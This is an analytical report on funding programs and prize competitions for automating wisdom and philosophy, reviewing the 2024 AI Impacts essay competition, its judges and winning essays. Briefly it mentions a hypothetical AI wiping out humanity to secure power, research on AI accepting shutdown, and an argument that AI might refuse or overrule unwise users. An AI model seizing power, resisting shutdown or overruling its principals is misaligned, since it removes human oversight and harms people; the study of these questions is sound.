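# Prizes, fellowships and funding programs for automating wisdom and philosophy

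## What these programs pay for, and how their results could show tractability

The automation of wisdom and philosophy is a small research area. People in it ask whether AI systems can answer questions that observation can't settle, and whether they can plan in ways that avoid very large mistakes. The area lies between academic philosophy and AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Since 2023 a handful of funders have paid for work in and around it, through essay prizes, fellowships for philosophers and for software builders, prizes and small grants for tools, and a standing research group. The people who run these programs want the area to get more attention. Whether it should depends a good deal on tractability, meaning how much progress an extra unit of money or labour produces, and the programs' own results are among the little evidence available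 on that.

### Wisdom, philosophy and four dangers

In 2024, the research organisation AI Impacts hosted an essay competition with $25,000 in prizes. Its organiser, Owen Cotton-Barratt, described wisdom in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* as "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". The opposite is a plan in which each clever step follows sensibly from the last, but whose makers forget why they started and end up working against their own goal. For example, a charity that sets out to hand out malaria nets might hire fundraisers to pay for more nets, then analysts to make the fundraisers more effective, then cut the net budget to keep the analysts. Cotton-Barratt also considers it wise to notice when an old way of framing a situation contains a bad assumption.

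Philosophy, on the same account, is "the activity of trying to find answers by thinking things through", without being able to observe the answers. Read literally, this definition also covers pure mathematics, but philosophy lacks proofs that others can check line by line. An unverifiable question is one whose answer we can't check by observation, experiment or proof, such as whether a given AI system is conscious. Cotton-Barratt was unsure whether wisdom and philosophy are one topic or two.

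Why would anyone want to automate either? Cotton-Barratt named four dangers that progress might reduce.

Unwise human actions come first on the list. People already do things they later regret, and AI will put them in situations where experience is little help. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), a nonprofit that helps new organisations get started, similarly worries that leaders could misread the situation or fail to coordinate. For example, a government might rush out a dangerous system because it wrongly believes a rival is about to do the same. Trusted, wise automated advice might prevent this.

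People can plan well and still make philosophical errors, which are mistakes about the underlying question. For example, they will have to decide whether some AI systems are conscious and whether those systems have rights. If they get this wrong, they could mistreat beings that suffer, or give protections and power to software that feels nothing.

Cotton-Barratt's example of an unwise AI action is a system wiping out humanity to secure its own power and later, on reflection, wishing it had not. A wiser system of the same intelligence might have held back.

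Philosophical errors by AI matter most if superintelligent systems end up running much of the world. One example involves acausal trade, in which two agents that can never communicate or affect each other each do what the other would want, because each expects a similar reasoner to do the same. A powerful system would make a large mistake by acting on this idea if it is confused, or by ignoring it if it is sound. Better understanding could make the AI more competent, or help people agree on which parts of their thinking they should not hand over to AI at all.

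Cotton-Barratt refused to say which danger was worst, and counted the breadth of the list in the area's favour, since work that helps with several threats may also help with threats nobody has thought of. That is a reasonable motive for exploring, but a weaker reason to back any particular project, because the remedies differ. For example, software that advises a minister does not improve the judgement of an AI agent acting on its own.

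### Three aims that people run together

In AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, David Manley, a University of Michigan philosopher who judged the entries, distinguished AI that helps people reason from AI that does philosophy itself and reaches conclusions on people's behalf. A program that maps the philosophical literature and shows which objections nobody has answered would be the first kind, and it would need no wisdom of its own. Reading the entries left Manley more optimistic that the second kind is possible but hesitant about whether it is desirable. He argued that people would want to inspect such a system's whole chain of reasoning before they trusted its hunches, and that the easier the chain is to read, the more the system improves human reasoning anyway. AI that does philosophy can therefore also help people reason, but mapping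 the literature well does not make a program able to do philosophy itself.

Some programs fund people to do philosophy about AI, which requires no automation. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran a fellowship whose fellows worked on questions such as whether and how advanced AI could pose an existential risk. Some of the same people are involved in both kinds of work. Elliott Thornley, for example, wrote papers during the fellowship about getting AI systems to accept being shut down, and now co-organises a contest for philosophy written by AI. But a good paper by Thornley about shutdown is no evidence that a language model could have written it.

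*AI Philosophy Competition* (Goodsell and Thornley, 2026) is the most direct example of a program for AI that does philosophy. It asked for essays written mostly by AI, along with a report on how the entrant produced them, and recruited David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and other philosophers as judges. Forethought Research, which also does its own work on AI and philosophy, funded it. The 2024 essay competition had the same stated aim, but several of its prizes went to proposals for reasoning-support tools, which help people judge, forecast or check facts without reaching conclusions for them.

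FLF has funded tools of that kind. It ran a twelve-week fellowship in 2025, and then a contest for ways of using AI to build trustworthy knowledge bases. *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* (Sourbut and Jacobson, 2026) announced the contest, whose test cases were the origins of COVID-19, the fear that a particle collider might create a black hole, and whether eggs are good for you.

*Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered CAIS fellows $60,000 each to do philosophy about AI. Good Ventures' grant record, *Center for AI Safety*, lists a $1,433,000 award in February 2023 that funded the fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness and some competition prizes.

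| Program | Aim | Run by | Dates | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy fellowship | People doing philosophy about AI | CAIS | January to August 2023 | $60,000 per fellow; grant of $1,433,000 for this and other work |
| Essay competition | AI doing philosophy, with some AI helping people reason | AI Impacts | Closed 14 July 2024 | $25,000 in prizes |
| Fellowship on AI for human reasoning | AI helping people reason | FLF | 14 July to 3 October 2025 | $25,000 to $50,000 per fellow |
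| Epistemic case study competition | AI helping people reason | FLF, through Sourbut and Jacobson | June to 19 July 2026 | About $200,000 set aside for prizes |
| AI Philosophy Competition | AI doing philosophy | Goodsell and Thornley | Closed 31 October 2026, results due at the end of January | $11,000 in prizes |

The largest single payment went to the aim least related to automation. The two contests for AI doing philosophy offered a total of $36,000, less than the top stipend for one FLF fellow.

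### Is this just capabilities work?

The usual argument for funding this work is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. For example, someone who expects engineered pandemics might fund vaccines and air filtration so that they arrive before the means of making new pathogens. This doesn't require stopping the dangerous technology.

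One objection is that an AI system that reasons better about philosophy probably reasons better about everything, including weapons and deception, so a program to automate philosophy is just a program to make AI more capable. Cotton-Barratt's answer begins with "Maybe!" and grants that high performance probably needs much stronger general abilities than AI had in 2024. But it argues that at any given level of general intelligence, a system's capacity for wisdom could keep up or fall behind, and that the bad worlds are those where people can automate smart actions well before they can automate wise ones. The work would then be worth doing for what it adds to wisdom at a fixed level of intelligence.

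That seems right to me as far as it goes, but it sets a demanding standard.

 

A program's results count in its favour only if they narrow the gap between how smart and how wise AI systems are. If a new general model improves at philosophy only as much as it improves at everything else, using it for philosophy doesn't change the order in which abilities arrive. Some proposals may widen the gap. Linh Chi Nguyen, another of the 2024 judges, liked an entry that suggested training models in "cross-context deduction" (roughly, drawing firm conclusions from premises scattered across different contexts), but guessed that the gain to philosophy would not justify the advance in dangerous capabilities.

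The objection applies less to reasoning-support tools. Sourbut and Jacobson say the hard problems lie in methodology, workflow design and usability as well as capability, and improving a workflow doesn't change the underlying model. The objection hardly applies to people doing philosophy about AI.

### Why an empty field proves little

Neglectedness is how little money and labour a problem now receives, and it affects tractability. In a toy model, progress grows with the logarithm of total spending so far, P = k ln R, where R is that spending and k is how readily the problem yields to effort. One more dollar then buys about k/R of progress, which is the tractability. Tractability is higher when R is small, because the first people into a field take the easiest problems, and lower when k is small. No amount of neglect makes up for a k close to zero.

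Take two problems on which the world has spent $1 million each. Another $100,000 buys k × ln(1.1), or about 0.095k, in both cases. If k is a hundred times larger for one problem, the same cheque buys a hundred times as much progress there, and yet the two look identical to anyone who only counts the money. (Real problems need not follow a logarithm. Some give nothing back until a team reaches a certain size, which makes the spending figure even less informative.)

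R may be small because nobody has looked, or because capable people looked, concluded that k was tiny and moved on to other work. An observer who sees only that the field is empty can't tell which happened.

There is decent testimony that the field is nearly empty. Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* reports that an organiser called AI for epistemics, the study of how and how well people and institutions form beliefs, "a tiny field". The organiser told the roughly forty participants that nearly everyone who cared about it might be in the room. Bradford Saad, an Oxford philosopher on the 2024 judging panel, thought there was very little work on automating wisdom.

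The explanation is more contested. FLF thinks many people have not yet had the space to take these prospects seriously, which is the "nobody has looked" explanation. A sceptic can point out that philosophers have worked on philosophy for a very long time and have few settled answers. But Sourbut and Jacobson think that, at least for reasoning-support tools, recent AI advances make the work "newly tractable". In the terms of the model, k used to be low and has gone up. If so, past failures are weaker evidence against tractability, and the way to find out is to pay some people to try.

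### What a program can show

A program can show whether the field attracts capable people. The 2024 competition drew 90 entries, only one of them obviously written by a language model, which is a decent turnout for a top prize of at most $10,000. But headcounts are a crude measure, because one experienced philosopher who changes fields may matter more than fifty people who spend a weekend on an entry.

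A program's results can also show whether the work it funded is any good. Judges can assess the work, but it is better evidence if people use it. Use is a practical check on a tool, but not on an essay about an unverifiable question. For such essays, the evidence is the opinion of judges chosen by the organisers, at least until somebody gets one of the proposed tests for philosophical reasoning to work. CAIS reported that its fellows had produced eighteen papers, which shows that the fellows were productive, but what other researchers did with the papers is better evidence of their quality.

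A program's results can also show whether the work continues after the funding ends. While a stipend lasts, people may do the work mainly for the money. If they continue unpaid, or persuade a second funder to pay, then they or the new funder have judged the work worth continuing.

One entry in FLF's 2026 contest illustrates these tests and their limits. In *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest*, Lewis (2026) describes building HowTruthful, a website where users rate a statement from one to five and list the points for and against it. He entered a set of instructions that let an AI agent turn documents and YouTube videos into that format. The judges disagreed about the interface but called the entry promising and gave him $5,000. Roughly 200 people had joined the contest's online forum. Some stayed after the contest, and Lewis and others kept improving their projects.

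But Lewis was already building HowTruthful before the contest, by his own account obsessively. He credits FLF with encouragement, a better way of describing the site, and changing his mind about AI, which he had refused to connect to the site in any form. The contest probably changed the direction of his work more than the amount of it, but nobody can be sure, because nobody knows what he would have done without it. This problem is worse for the 2024 competition. Entrants could submit pieces they had already published earlier that year, so a prize could go to an essay written before its author had heard of the competition.

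The remedy is to compare the winners with people as similar as possible who did not get the money. The 2024 competition left 76 entries without a prize, and following up with those entrants would cost little. But the judges gave prizes to the entries they thought better, so a plain comparison would partly measure talent. Only the entrants who narrowly missed a prize would be a fair match, and there might be a dozen of them, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Choosing winners by lottery among applicants of roughly equal merit would give a cleaner comparison, but it would also involve too few people.

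Even a good comparison group would measure only the effect of one program at one size, whereas tractability depends on what additional funding would achieve. An initial prize competition may mostly collect ideas that people already had, leaving few for a second competition of the same size. To learn how returns change, funders would have to run programs of different sizes, or repeat one and see whether the entries get better.

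Contests also tend to attract favorable results. Sourbut and Jacobson invited critiques "indicating less tractability than we might have thought", which most funders don't do, but they warned that such entries were unlikely to win the biggest prizes without follow-up work.

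## The 2024 essay competition: rules, judging and verdicts

Owen Cotton-Barratt announced the competition on 16 April 2024, with a deadline of 14 July. Unnamed donors funded it. Cotton-Barratt would accept any writing that had not appeared before 2024, even a fictional business plan for a company working on the problem, though he mostly had in mind essays of 500 to 5,000 words. Entrants could use AI if they disclosed how. Answering a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said one person could submit several entries, as long as they weren't the same analysis rewritten in different styles. Winners had to publish their work to collect the money.

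He said the competition was loosely defined because the organisers weren't certain what they wanted to know. They suggested questions in four categories and waited to see where people could contribute.

- Automation of wisdom: which kinds of good thinking are most important to automate early, what they consist of, what traps catch thinking that is smart but unwise, and how anyone could measure any of this.
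- Automation of philosophy: what sorts of philosophy language models do well or badly, how fast they are improving compared with other tasks, which training or prompting helps, and how researchers could test models on new questions while holding back known answers.
- Thinking ahead: which parts of the research AI could take over in time, which core would still need people, whether ordinary technical progress will solve the problem anyway, and what to start on now.
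- Ecosystems: which institutions should house the research, what incentives might drag it towards less important questions, and what proofs, audits or track records would let officials and voters correctly trust advice from AI.

Under the second heading, Cotton-Barratt also asked whether a technique helps philosophy more than other kinds of reasoning. A good answer would do much to settle whether work on automating philosophy just makes AI more capable.

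### Who judged, and on what

Cotton-Barratt listed four judging criteria: whether an entry tackled an important facet of the topic, whether it contained good analysis or valuable new ideas, whether the writing was clear, succinct and suitably confident, and whether the judges were excited to see someone build on it. The judges did not have to decide whether an entry was correct, which would have been impossible for much of this subject. The last criterion is partly a forecast of whether an essay will lead to useful work.

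He named five judges. Andreas Stuhlmüller runs Elicit, a company that builds AI to support scientific reasoning, and earlier founded Ought, a nonprofit with a similar aim. Bradford Saad had a background in philosophy of mind and had spent a few years working on catastrophic risks from AI, including the risk that AI agents cause disasters through philosophical errors. David Manley had worked on semantics, ontology and epistemology. Linh Chi Nguyen studies AI systems' decision theories, the principles by which they choose between actions. The fifth, Wei Dai, withdrew from the formal judging because of what AI Impacts described only as "timing issues".

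Stuhlmüller and Nguyen were already keen on the area. Saad had been "somewhat skeptical" that automating wisdom would be a fruitful line of research, so his change of mind is more interesting than their enthusiasm.

Judges were to assess entries for the main prizes without knowing who wrote them, where feasible, and could favour early-career entrants for the smaller prizes. Blind judging is difficult in a field this small. Saad recused himself from one entry because he had worked with its author on a related project.

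### Ninety entries and a new prize schedule

AI Impacts received 90 entries. Cotton-Barratt had hoped to contact the winners within four weeks of the deadline, but the judges' discussions took longer, and he finished emailing the winners on 22 September, ten weeks after the deadline. The winners then received the judges' feedback and could revise their essays, and AI Impacts (2024) put prize-winning essays on its website in October. The judges' published comments mostly concern the original versions, and the winners have since addressed some of the criticisms.

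The judges also changed the prizes. The table lists the planned category prizes as third to sixth places, which only roughly matches how they would have been awarded.

| Place | Planned | Awarded |
|---|---|---|
| First | $10,000 | $7,000 (Rudolf Laine) |
| Second | $5,000 | $6,000 (Thane Ruthenis) |
| Third | $2,000, best in category | $4,000 (Chris Leong) |
| Fourth | $2,000, best in category | $3,000 (Gabriel Recchia) |
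| Fifth and sixth | $2,000 each, best in category | $500 each |
| Seventh to tenth | $500 each | $500 each |
| Eleventh to fourteenth | Nothing | $500 each |
| Total | $25,000 | $25,000 |

The judges agreed more about which four entries were best than about how to rank them, so they split $20,000 among the four according to their average views. They thought a good number of other entries also deserved prizes, and divided the remaining $5,000 into ten equal ones.

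AI Impacts dropped the category prizes because many entries belonged to more than one category and different people would have sorted them differently. It wanted to keep any promise that entrants might reasonably have relied on, such as a minimum of $2,000 for the best entry in a category. It could say it had done so because every category had an entry in the top four. But under the April rules, the first and second prize winners could not also win category prizes, so four more people would have received $2,000 each. Only two people below second place received that much. The change therefore came at the expense of the first prize and of about two entrants just below the top four.

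That is slightly unfair, but the rest of the change looks sensible. Challenge Works (2026), which has run more than a hundred prizes, warns in a research review that entrants may stop trusting a contest if its organisers change the terms too often. Changing them once is probably fine.

### What $280 an entry bought

The prize money averaged about $278 per entry, or about $1,790 for each of the fourteen winning entries. These figures exclude the time of the organiser and judges, which must have been considerable, as they discussed the entries in depth and wrote pages of comments. The averages are also per entry rather than per person, and one runner-up, Jordan Arel, wrote a series of four essays.

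Two earlier AI safety contests are useful comparisons. The AI Alignment Prize, which ran for four rounds starting in 2017, paid for work on making AI systems do what people intend. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for algorithms that would get an AI system to report honestly what it knows. The entry counts and prize money for the AI Alignment Prize come from a wiki page on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers.

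| Contest | Entries | Prize money | Per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | 40 | $15,000 | $375 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 2 | 37 | $15,000 | $405 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 3 | 12 | $10,000 | $833 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 4 | 10 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Alignment Research Center, 2022 | 197 | $274,000 | $1,391 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 90 | $25,000 | $278 |

The 2024 competition was cheap by this measure, but contests that attract many quick entries score well on it, and an essay on wisdom is probably quicker to write than an algorithm.

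The Alignment Prize is more instructive because its organisers repeated it. Entries fell by three quarters over the four rounds, and the last round had the most money and the fewest entries. Mowshowitz and Slepnev wrote in *Announcement* that the prize had stimulated a lot of good work but that falling participation made it not worth continuing in that form. The LessWrong page also mentions the prize's lack of prestige and the demands on the organisers' time. A second essay competition might do better, but this is the closest precedent, and it gives funders reason to doubt that another $25,000 would bring another 90 entries.

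### What the judges concluded

Stuhlmüller's reaction to the entries was "Wow, this area really needs a lot of work". He wanted work in the area to improve our understanding of the relevant concepts, reason soundly, and connect to experiments, observations or something somebody had built. He thought the essays had, on average, about one to one and a half of these three features.

He didn't find this discouraging. Different essays had different features, so he saw no sign of a limit built into the subject. He suggested that further work could take any essay, see which feature it lacks, and develop it in that direction. His inference is a bit quick. That some essays are conceptually rich and others concrete shows that each quality is achievable, but not that one essay can have both. Perhaps the deepest conceptual questions about wisdom are the hardest to connect to an experiment. Developing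 essays as he suggested would be an easy way to test this.

The score probably also overstates the quality of the entries as a whole. Cotton-Barratt planned to shortlist entries before the panel saw them, and if he did, Stuhlmüller was describing the better ones.

Before reading the entries, Saad expected big theoretical insights about automating philosophy to be extremely hard to come by, and the entries made him more confident of this. He had been mildly hopeful about narrower theoretical questions and about practical work, and he became more hopeful about both. He also came to think that there was more fruitful theoretical work to do on wisdom than he had supposed, and that automating wisdom was worth at least some more effort.

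Saad's pessimism about big theory deserves less weight than his optimism about practical work. He would like to see foundational work by AI researchers together with senior philosophers who know several areas of the subject, such as David Chalmers, Alan Hájek and Timothy Williamson. A thirteen-week contest with a top prize of $10,000 was unlikely to attract such teams, so their absence from the results is weak evidence about what they could do. The practical jobs he listed need no theoretical breakthrough. They include building datasets and tests of philosophical reasoning, using existing software to help philosophers keep track of each other's work, and constructing small demonstrations of the philosophical mistakes that could lead a powerful AI system to disaster.

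Manley was impressed by how varied and practical the proposals for helping people reason were. He was less enthusiastic about making AI systems themselves wise or good at philosophy. He thought the most pressing problem on which people need AI's help is alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. He guessed that tools for supporting human reasoning could help a good deal with alignment, and doubted that wise or philosophical AI would be a very useful step towards solving it, except for systems trained to reason about human values carefully and in a way people can follow.

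If Manley is right, the competition's most useful results concern tools that support reasoning, not the automation of wisdom and philosophy named in its title. A critic might reply that aligning an AI system means deciding what to align it to, which is a philosophical problem, and that people may need help with that too. Manley concedes part of this by making an exception. The two positions differ on whether careful reasoning about values can be taught on its own or requires general philosophical skill, and no entry settled that.

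All three judges ended up favouring concrete work, but they had read the same entries and discussed them, so their views were not independent. Nguyen commented on individual essays but wrote no closing assessment.

### The questions that went unanswered

Stuhlmüller also noticed that none of the essays seemed to directly address some of the "excellent questions" in the announcement, especially those under Thinking ahead and Ecosystems, though he didn't list which. This seems to conflict with AI Impacts' remark that the top four entries covered every category. Probably both are true, because entrants stated their own category on the form, and an essay can discuss the future of wisdom in general terms without answering any of the listed questions.

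The neglected headings include the questions a funder most needs answered. One is whether ordinary technical progress or social pressures will solve the problem by default, in which case money spent on it now would achieve very little. Another is which parts of the research will need people and which can wait for better AI. Some questions under the other headings were also neglected. Judging by their summaries, none of the fourteen winners measured how quickly AI was improving at philosophy compared with other tasks.

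The rules partly explain this. Cotton-Barratt admitted in a footnote that the schedule was tight for thoroughly researched papers, and invited people to submit the core of an argument and expand it later. Measuring a trend takes months, and often a budget for running models, so a small chance of winning $10,000 seems like too little reason to start.

### How much one contest can show

In a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found only a few studies of prizes that convincingly estimate what would have happened without them. Challenge Works, which runs prizes and so had a strong incentive to find better evidence, reached much the same view about four years later. The 2024 competition had no comparison group either.

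Both reviews recommend prizes for cases where the goal is clear and the way to reach it is not. A prize for the first team to land a robot on the Moon is an example, since the funder need not know how to do it and pays nothing if everyone fails. In this competition the goal was unclear too, and the organisers were partly paying for a better idea of what to aim at. They reserved the right to withhold prizes if no entry merited one, but called that unlikely. The judges would almost certainly have found some essays worth a prize, so the fourteen they chose are weak evidence of progress.

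The entrants also chose themselves and worked without guaranteed pay, and most entries earned nothing. If an entry took twenty hours (a guess), entrants worked 1,800 hours in total for $25,000, or about $14 an hour. Rethink Priorities reports that entrants in historical contests generally spent more than the prize was worth, which funders tend to count as an advantage. But it restricts who enters, because people with a salary, a scholarship or an existing draft can risk twenty unpaid hours, while people who would have to give up paid work for three months mostly can't.

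So the competition probably understated how much careful empirical work people would do if they were paid in advance. Existing drafts created the opposite bias by making the area look easy, but this bias seems smaller for the questions nobody answered, which are mostly the ones that take time.

One commenter on the Cotton-Barratt announcement on LessWrong called low tractability a central feature of the area, but thought it worth working on because progress now would make later progress easier to measure. The results don't refute the claim of low tractability. A funder could test it using Stuhlmüller's approach, by paying a few of the fourteen winners and a few of the unsuccessful entrants to spend three months adding whatever their essays lacked. Judges who don't know which is which would then score the drafts before and after.

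## The winning essays: what they argued and what their authors did next

Two essays that tried to define wisdom, by Rudolf Laine and Thane Ruthenis, won just over half of the competition's $25,000. Most of the other winners proposed something to build, such as a dataset, a map of the philosophical literature or an adviser for governments. The definitions matter to the builders because someone who thinks wisdom is a store of tested habits will train a different machine from someone who thinks it is the ability to doubt one's own plans.

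### Wisdom as a store of answers

Laine started from what people associate with intelligence and wisdom. They tend to see intelligence as quick, inventive and easy to check, and wisdom as slow, hard to justify and learned from elders or long experience. He argued that much of the contrast comes from two ways of arriving at a good answer, and took their names from *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an earlier post by the AI researcher Beren Millidge.

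Direct optimisation means searching for an answer on the spot. A chess program that works this way looks at the legal moves, plays out what might follow each one, and picks the move that scores best. Given a position x, it chooses the move y that maximises R(x, y), an estimate of how good that move is. It plays better on a faster computer because it can consider more moves or judge each one more carefully.

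Amortised optimisation means applying data and computation from the past. A game-playing program that works this way trains on an enormous number of earlier games and turns them into a function that maps a position directly to a move. It does nearly all its computation before the game starts, so extra speed during play helps little. More or better past games help a lot, whoever played them. The simplest version is a notebook of what worked last time. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast amounts of text, are made this way, though users can also set them to search through options.

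People do both, and Laine's favourite example of the second is the arrow made by the Fuegians of South America, which takes fourteen steps, seven tools and six materials. No one person invented the method or could have. Laine argues that a wise person is good at using inherited results like this one to produce new ones.

That could help people avoid large-scale errors because large plans require experience of what tends to work. The number of possible plans multiplies with each step, and thirty options at each of ten steps give about 590 trillion. Nobody can search them all, so a planner has to discard most of them by rules of thumb or think in larger units, the way governments plan in terms of allies and economies rather than single army divisions. Both methods depend on that experience.

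Laine then asked whether AI would make this kind of wisdom obsolete, and built a small model. Let I(t) be the amount of direct optimisation going on in the world at time t, and A(t) the stock of past results that people can still use:

A(t) = ∫₀ᵗ w(t − s) I(s) ds

Here w(t − s) is the fraction, between 0 and 1, of the results from time s that still apply at time t. Only changes in the ratio r = A/I are meaningful. When r rises, people do better to rely on experience, and when it falls, they do better to work things out afresh.

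He tried three patterns of growth in I and three ways for old results to lose relevance. Solving the integrals shows where r ends up in each case.

| Old results lose relevance | I stays constant | I grows as a power of t | I grows exponentially at rate g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | r rises in proportion to t | r rises in proportion to t | 1/g |
| All at once, after a time T | T | T | (1 − e^(−gT))/g |
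| Gradually, at rate c | 1/c | 1/c | 1/(c + g) |

(Laine lists the middle case in the bottom row as one where r keeps rising. The integral settles at 1/c, which is also what his own explanation of that case implies.)

No value in the table falls to zero, and he concluded that civilisation will probably go on relying on its accumulated results even if AI greatly speeds up growth. He called the shift towards direct optimisation slight, but its size depends on the rates assumed. If results lose relevance at 5% a year and growth rises from 2% to 20%, r falls from about 14 to 4.

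The result also holds only if growth is no faster than exponential. If the growth rate keeps climbing, r approaches zero however well old results hold their value, because the present outgrows the entire past. People who fear an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, expect something like this. Laine did say the model is less useful just after a very fast takeoff, but that understates the gap.

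One extension seems more robust. A single person controls a tiny share of the world's thinking but can draw on most of its accumulated results. If I grows in line with population, the ratio that matters to an individual is proportional to A, which keeps rising. That would help explain why education has become more valuable. Small groups out-think big organisations today because human minds are hard to combine, but AI that improves with every extra chip might reverse that.

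In comments published by AI Impacts, David Manley objects that amortised optimisation doesn't separate wise habits from unwise ones. Two arrow-makers might follow the same inherited method. One knows that generations have refined it and that he's unlikely to do better from scratch. The other copies it out of superstition, and would copy a harmful custom just as faithfully. Both draw on the same stored result, but the first is wiser because of explicit reasoning, which falls on the "intelligence" side of Laine's divide. Selection also often favours things that do nobody any good, and plenty of ideas spread simply because they are catchy.

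Laine partly answered this with the example of manioc, a root that slowly poisons people who don't prepare it by a laborious traditional method. A clever villager might find that plain boiling seems to work, convince his friends, and fall ill twenty years later without knowing why. A villager who sticks to tradition can't explain the method, but he has seen tradition work again and again, and Laine rightly thinks this kind of induction is respectable enough. But it is also a reason for trusting the tradition, and Manley's point was that wisdom lies in having such a reason. A villager who kept to his customs after watching them fail repeatedly would be foolish, even if he gave all the same answers.

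Manley was commenting on an earlier draft that made a bolder claim, and Laine concedes in the published essays that amortised optimisation alone does not make a decision wise. The other judges liked the work. Bradford Saad was persuaded that the distinction explains a lot of the difference between intelligence and wisdom. Linh Chi Nguyen trusted Laine because he kept raising her objections himself a paragraph or so after she thought of them, but she found no big original idea and had trouble remembering the contents afterwards. Laine split the entry into three in response.

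She thought the part on practical uses was the weakest, though it contains a worrying observation about copying. Human customs spread when people imitate whoever seems successful, even if nobody knows why the custom works. Fijian women avoid shark meat in pregnancy, which prevents birth defects, though no one there could have traced the defects to the meat. AI systems could spread behaviors much faster, because the best system at a task can replace all the others overnight. Laine wanted researchers to measure which cues lead one AI to copy another. He also suggested using AI to run cheap war games for situations with little history to learn from, like the arrival of AI. He was gloomier about errors that come from having the wrong concepts. In 2024 he pointed out that no LLM had been the main source of the idea behind even a decent research paper, which is no longer true.

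### Wisdom as second thoughts

In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis calls for definitions precise enough to tell a successful piece of philosophy from a failed one. He believes the lack of such definitions is the main obstacle to automating the work and attracting money for it. Without knowing what success is, a funder can't split a project into parts, train people for it or tell whether it went well.

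He defined philosophy as deriving new ontologies, by which he meant small sets of concepts that give fairly accurate predictions about nearly everything in a domain. Chemistry's ontology, for example, includes atoms, molecules and reactions. Phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released, was a bad ontology because the theory had to change from case to case. Phlogiston needed positive weight in some materials and negative weight in metals, which get heavier when they burn.

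The formal version borrows from the researcher John Wentworth. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be detailed facts about a system, and let H be a proposed set of high-level facts. H is a good ontology if, once you know it, the other details tell you almost nothing more about any one of them:

P(Lᵢ | H, all the other L's) ≈ P(Lᵢ | H)

If you don't know how fast a gear is spinning, you can learn a lot about all its other teeth by watching one move. Once you know the speed and the material, its parts differ only by small defects, and you can study each one separately.

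Ruthenis argues that finding H from the details is philosophical reasoning, which takes many examples and much trial and error. Moving between H and the details once H is known is ordinary thinking, even when it is very difficult, like estimating what a reactor fault would do to energy policy. On this view, philosophy as a discipline is the same search applied to the whole of experience, which would explain why solved problems stop being philosophy. When somebody finds concepts that let people study matter or minds without thinking about everything else, specialists take over and the subject becomes physics or psychology.

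Ruthenis defines wisdom separately, as heuristics about heuristics. Someone with an early appointment who is still reading at one in the morning might decide to read one more chapter, since fifteen minutes will hardly matter. But last week they kept reasoning that way until 6:40. A wise reader accepts that fifteen minutes will hardly matter, but considers what happens to people who keep reasoning that way, and goes to bed. In Ruthenis's notation, an ordinary heuristic runs backwards from a desired outcome Y to an action X that would cause it. Wisdom takes the whole heuristic as its input and predicts the outcome it will really bring about: (Y → X) → Y. The same reasoning applies to a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy one. Five lives outweigh one in a single case, but if hospitals followed that rule, people would stop going to them.

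This account fits the competition's own definition of wisdom, thinking that avoids large-scale errors, better than Laine's does. Each of the examples involves a plan that looks fine to whoever made it. Manley also thought the account made finer distinctions. It can explain why GPT-1, an early language model consisting entirely of amortised optimisation, is not wise, and why a person can sometimes work out a wise rule without any experience of the subject.

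Some cognitive scientists and AI researchers had reached a similar view. A *Summary* posted in November 2024 describes a paper by Johnson, Karimi, Bengio and colleagues, who define wisdom as the ability to handle problems too novel, ambiguous or complex to compute an answer to. They attribute much of this ability to metacognition (reflecting on and regulating one's own thinking) and say AI research has neglected it.

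The judges gave Ruthenis second prize but cautioned readers about his essay. Manley said it captured something characteristic of philosophers that other theorists also do. For example, physicists argue over ontologies when they debate whether strings are among the basic constituents of the world, but that debate is physics. He argued that a question belongs to physics rather than the philosophy of physics if evidence could settle it in principle. This is close to the competition's original definition, which depends on the answer being unobservable.

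He also raised a technical problem. "Tree" is compatible with many exact descriptions that rule each other out, such as a tree with 10,000 leaves and a tree with 10,001. If the L's are such descriptions, knowing that one is true gives the others a probability of zero, so no H can make them independent. This doesn't seem to be a problem for the published essay, because its L's are either parts of one system or separate examples of a kind (this tree and that tree), and those don't exclude each other. Manley may have been reading a less clear draft.

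Nguyen thought Ruthenis stated many claims without arguing for them, and would have liked more engagement with existing literature. Saad, an academic philosopher, had already seen many of the interesting ideas in writing by the Rationalists, the online community around LessWrong, and suspected that colleagues who hadn't read any of it would overestimate the essay's originality. He also thought Ruthenis theorised about philosophy without showing much familiarity with it.

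Ruthenis addresses one of the competition's most neglected questions, whether the problem will solve itself. He thinks it partly will, because any system able to discover new concepts and plan over long periods would find philosophy and wisdom useful and so acquire them. The remaining problem is that the people giving it orders may be unwise. If someone tells an obedient superhuman AI to end world hunger, it could drop crates of food from helicopters, as the person is picturing, warn them that sudden large-scale activity could alarm other governments, or refuse because they are too confused to make decisions of this size. An AI could understand all the philosophy and still carry out a foolish command unless its designers had made it question commands, and they would need some wisdom to think of that.

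If that's right, funders have less reason to pay for making AI wise and more reason to pay for deciding when it should overrule or slow down its users. But the argument depends heavily on Ruthenis's definition of general intelligence, which requires the ability to discover new concepts. That definition rules out a general AI that can't do philosophy, and his reassurance doesn't cover very capable systems that fall short of it. He thought LLMs fell short, and was very sceptical that they could help philosophy beyond teaching people things. He was writing about the models of 2024, and those of 2026 are far stronger.

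### Two reasons for caution

Oscar Delaney won $500 for *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, in which he argued against the competition's premise. He objected that defining wisdom as being "good at avoiding large-scale errors" would cover any competent reasoner, including generals and logistics experts. He instead defined it as the ability to form good views about important topics by intuition.

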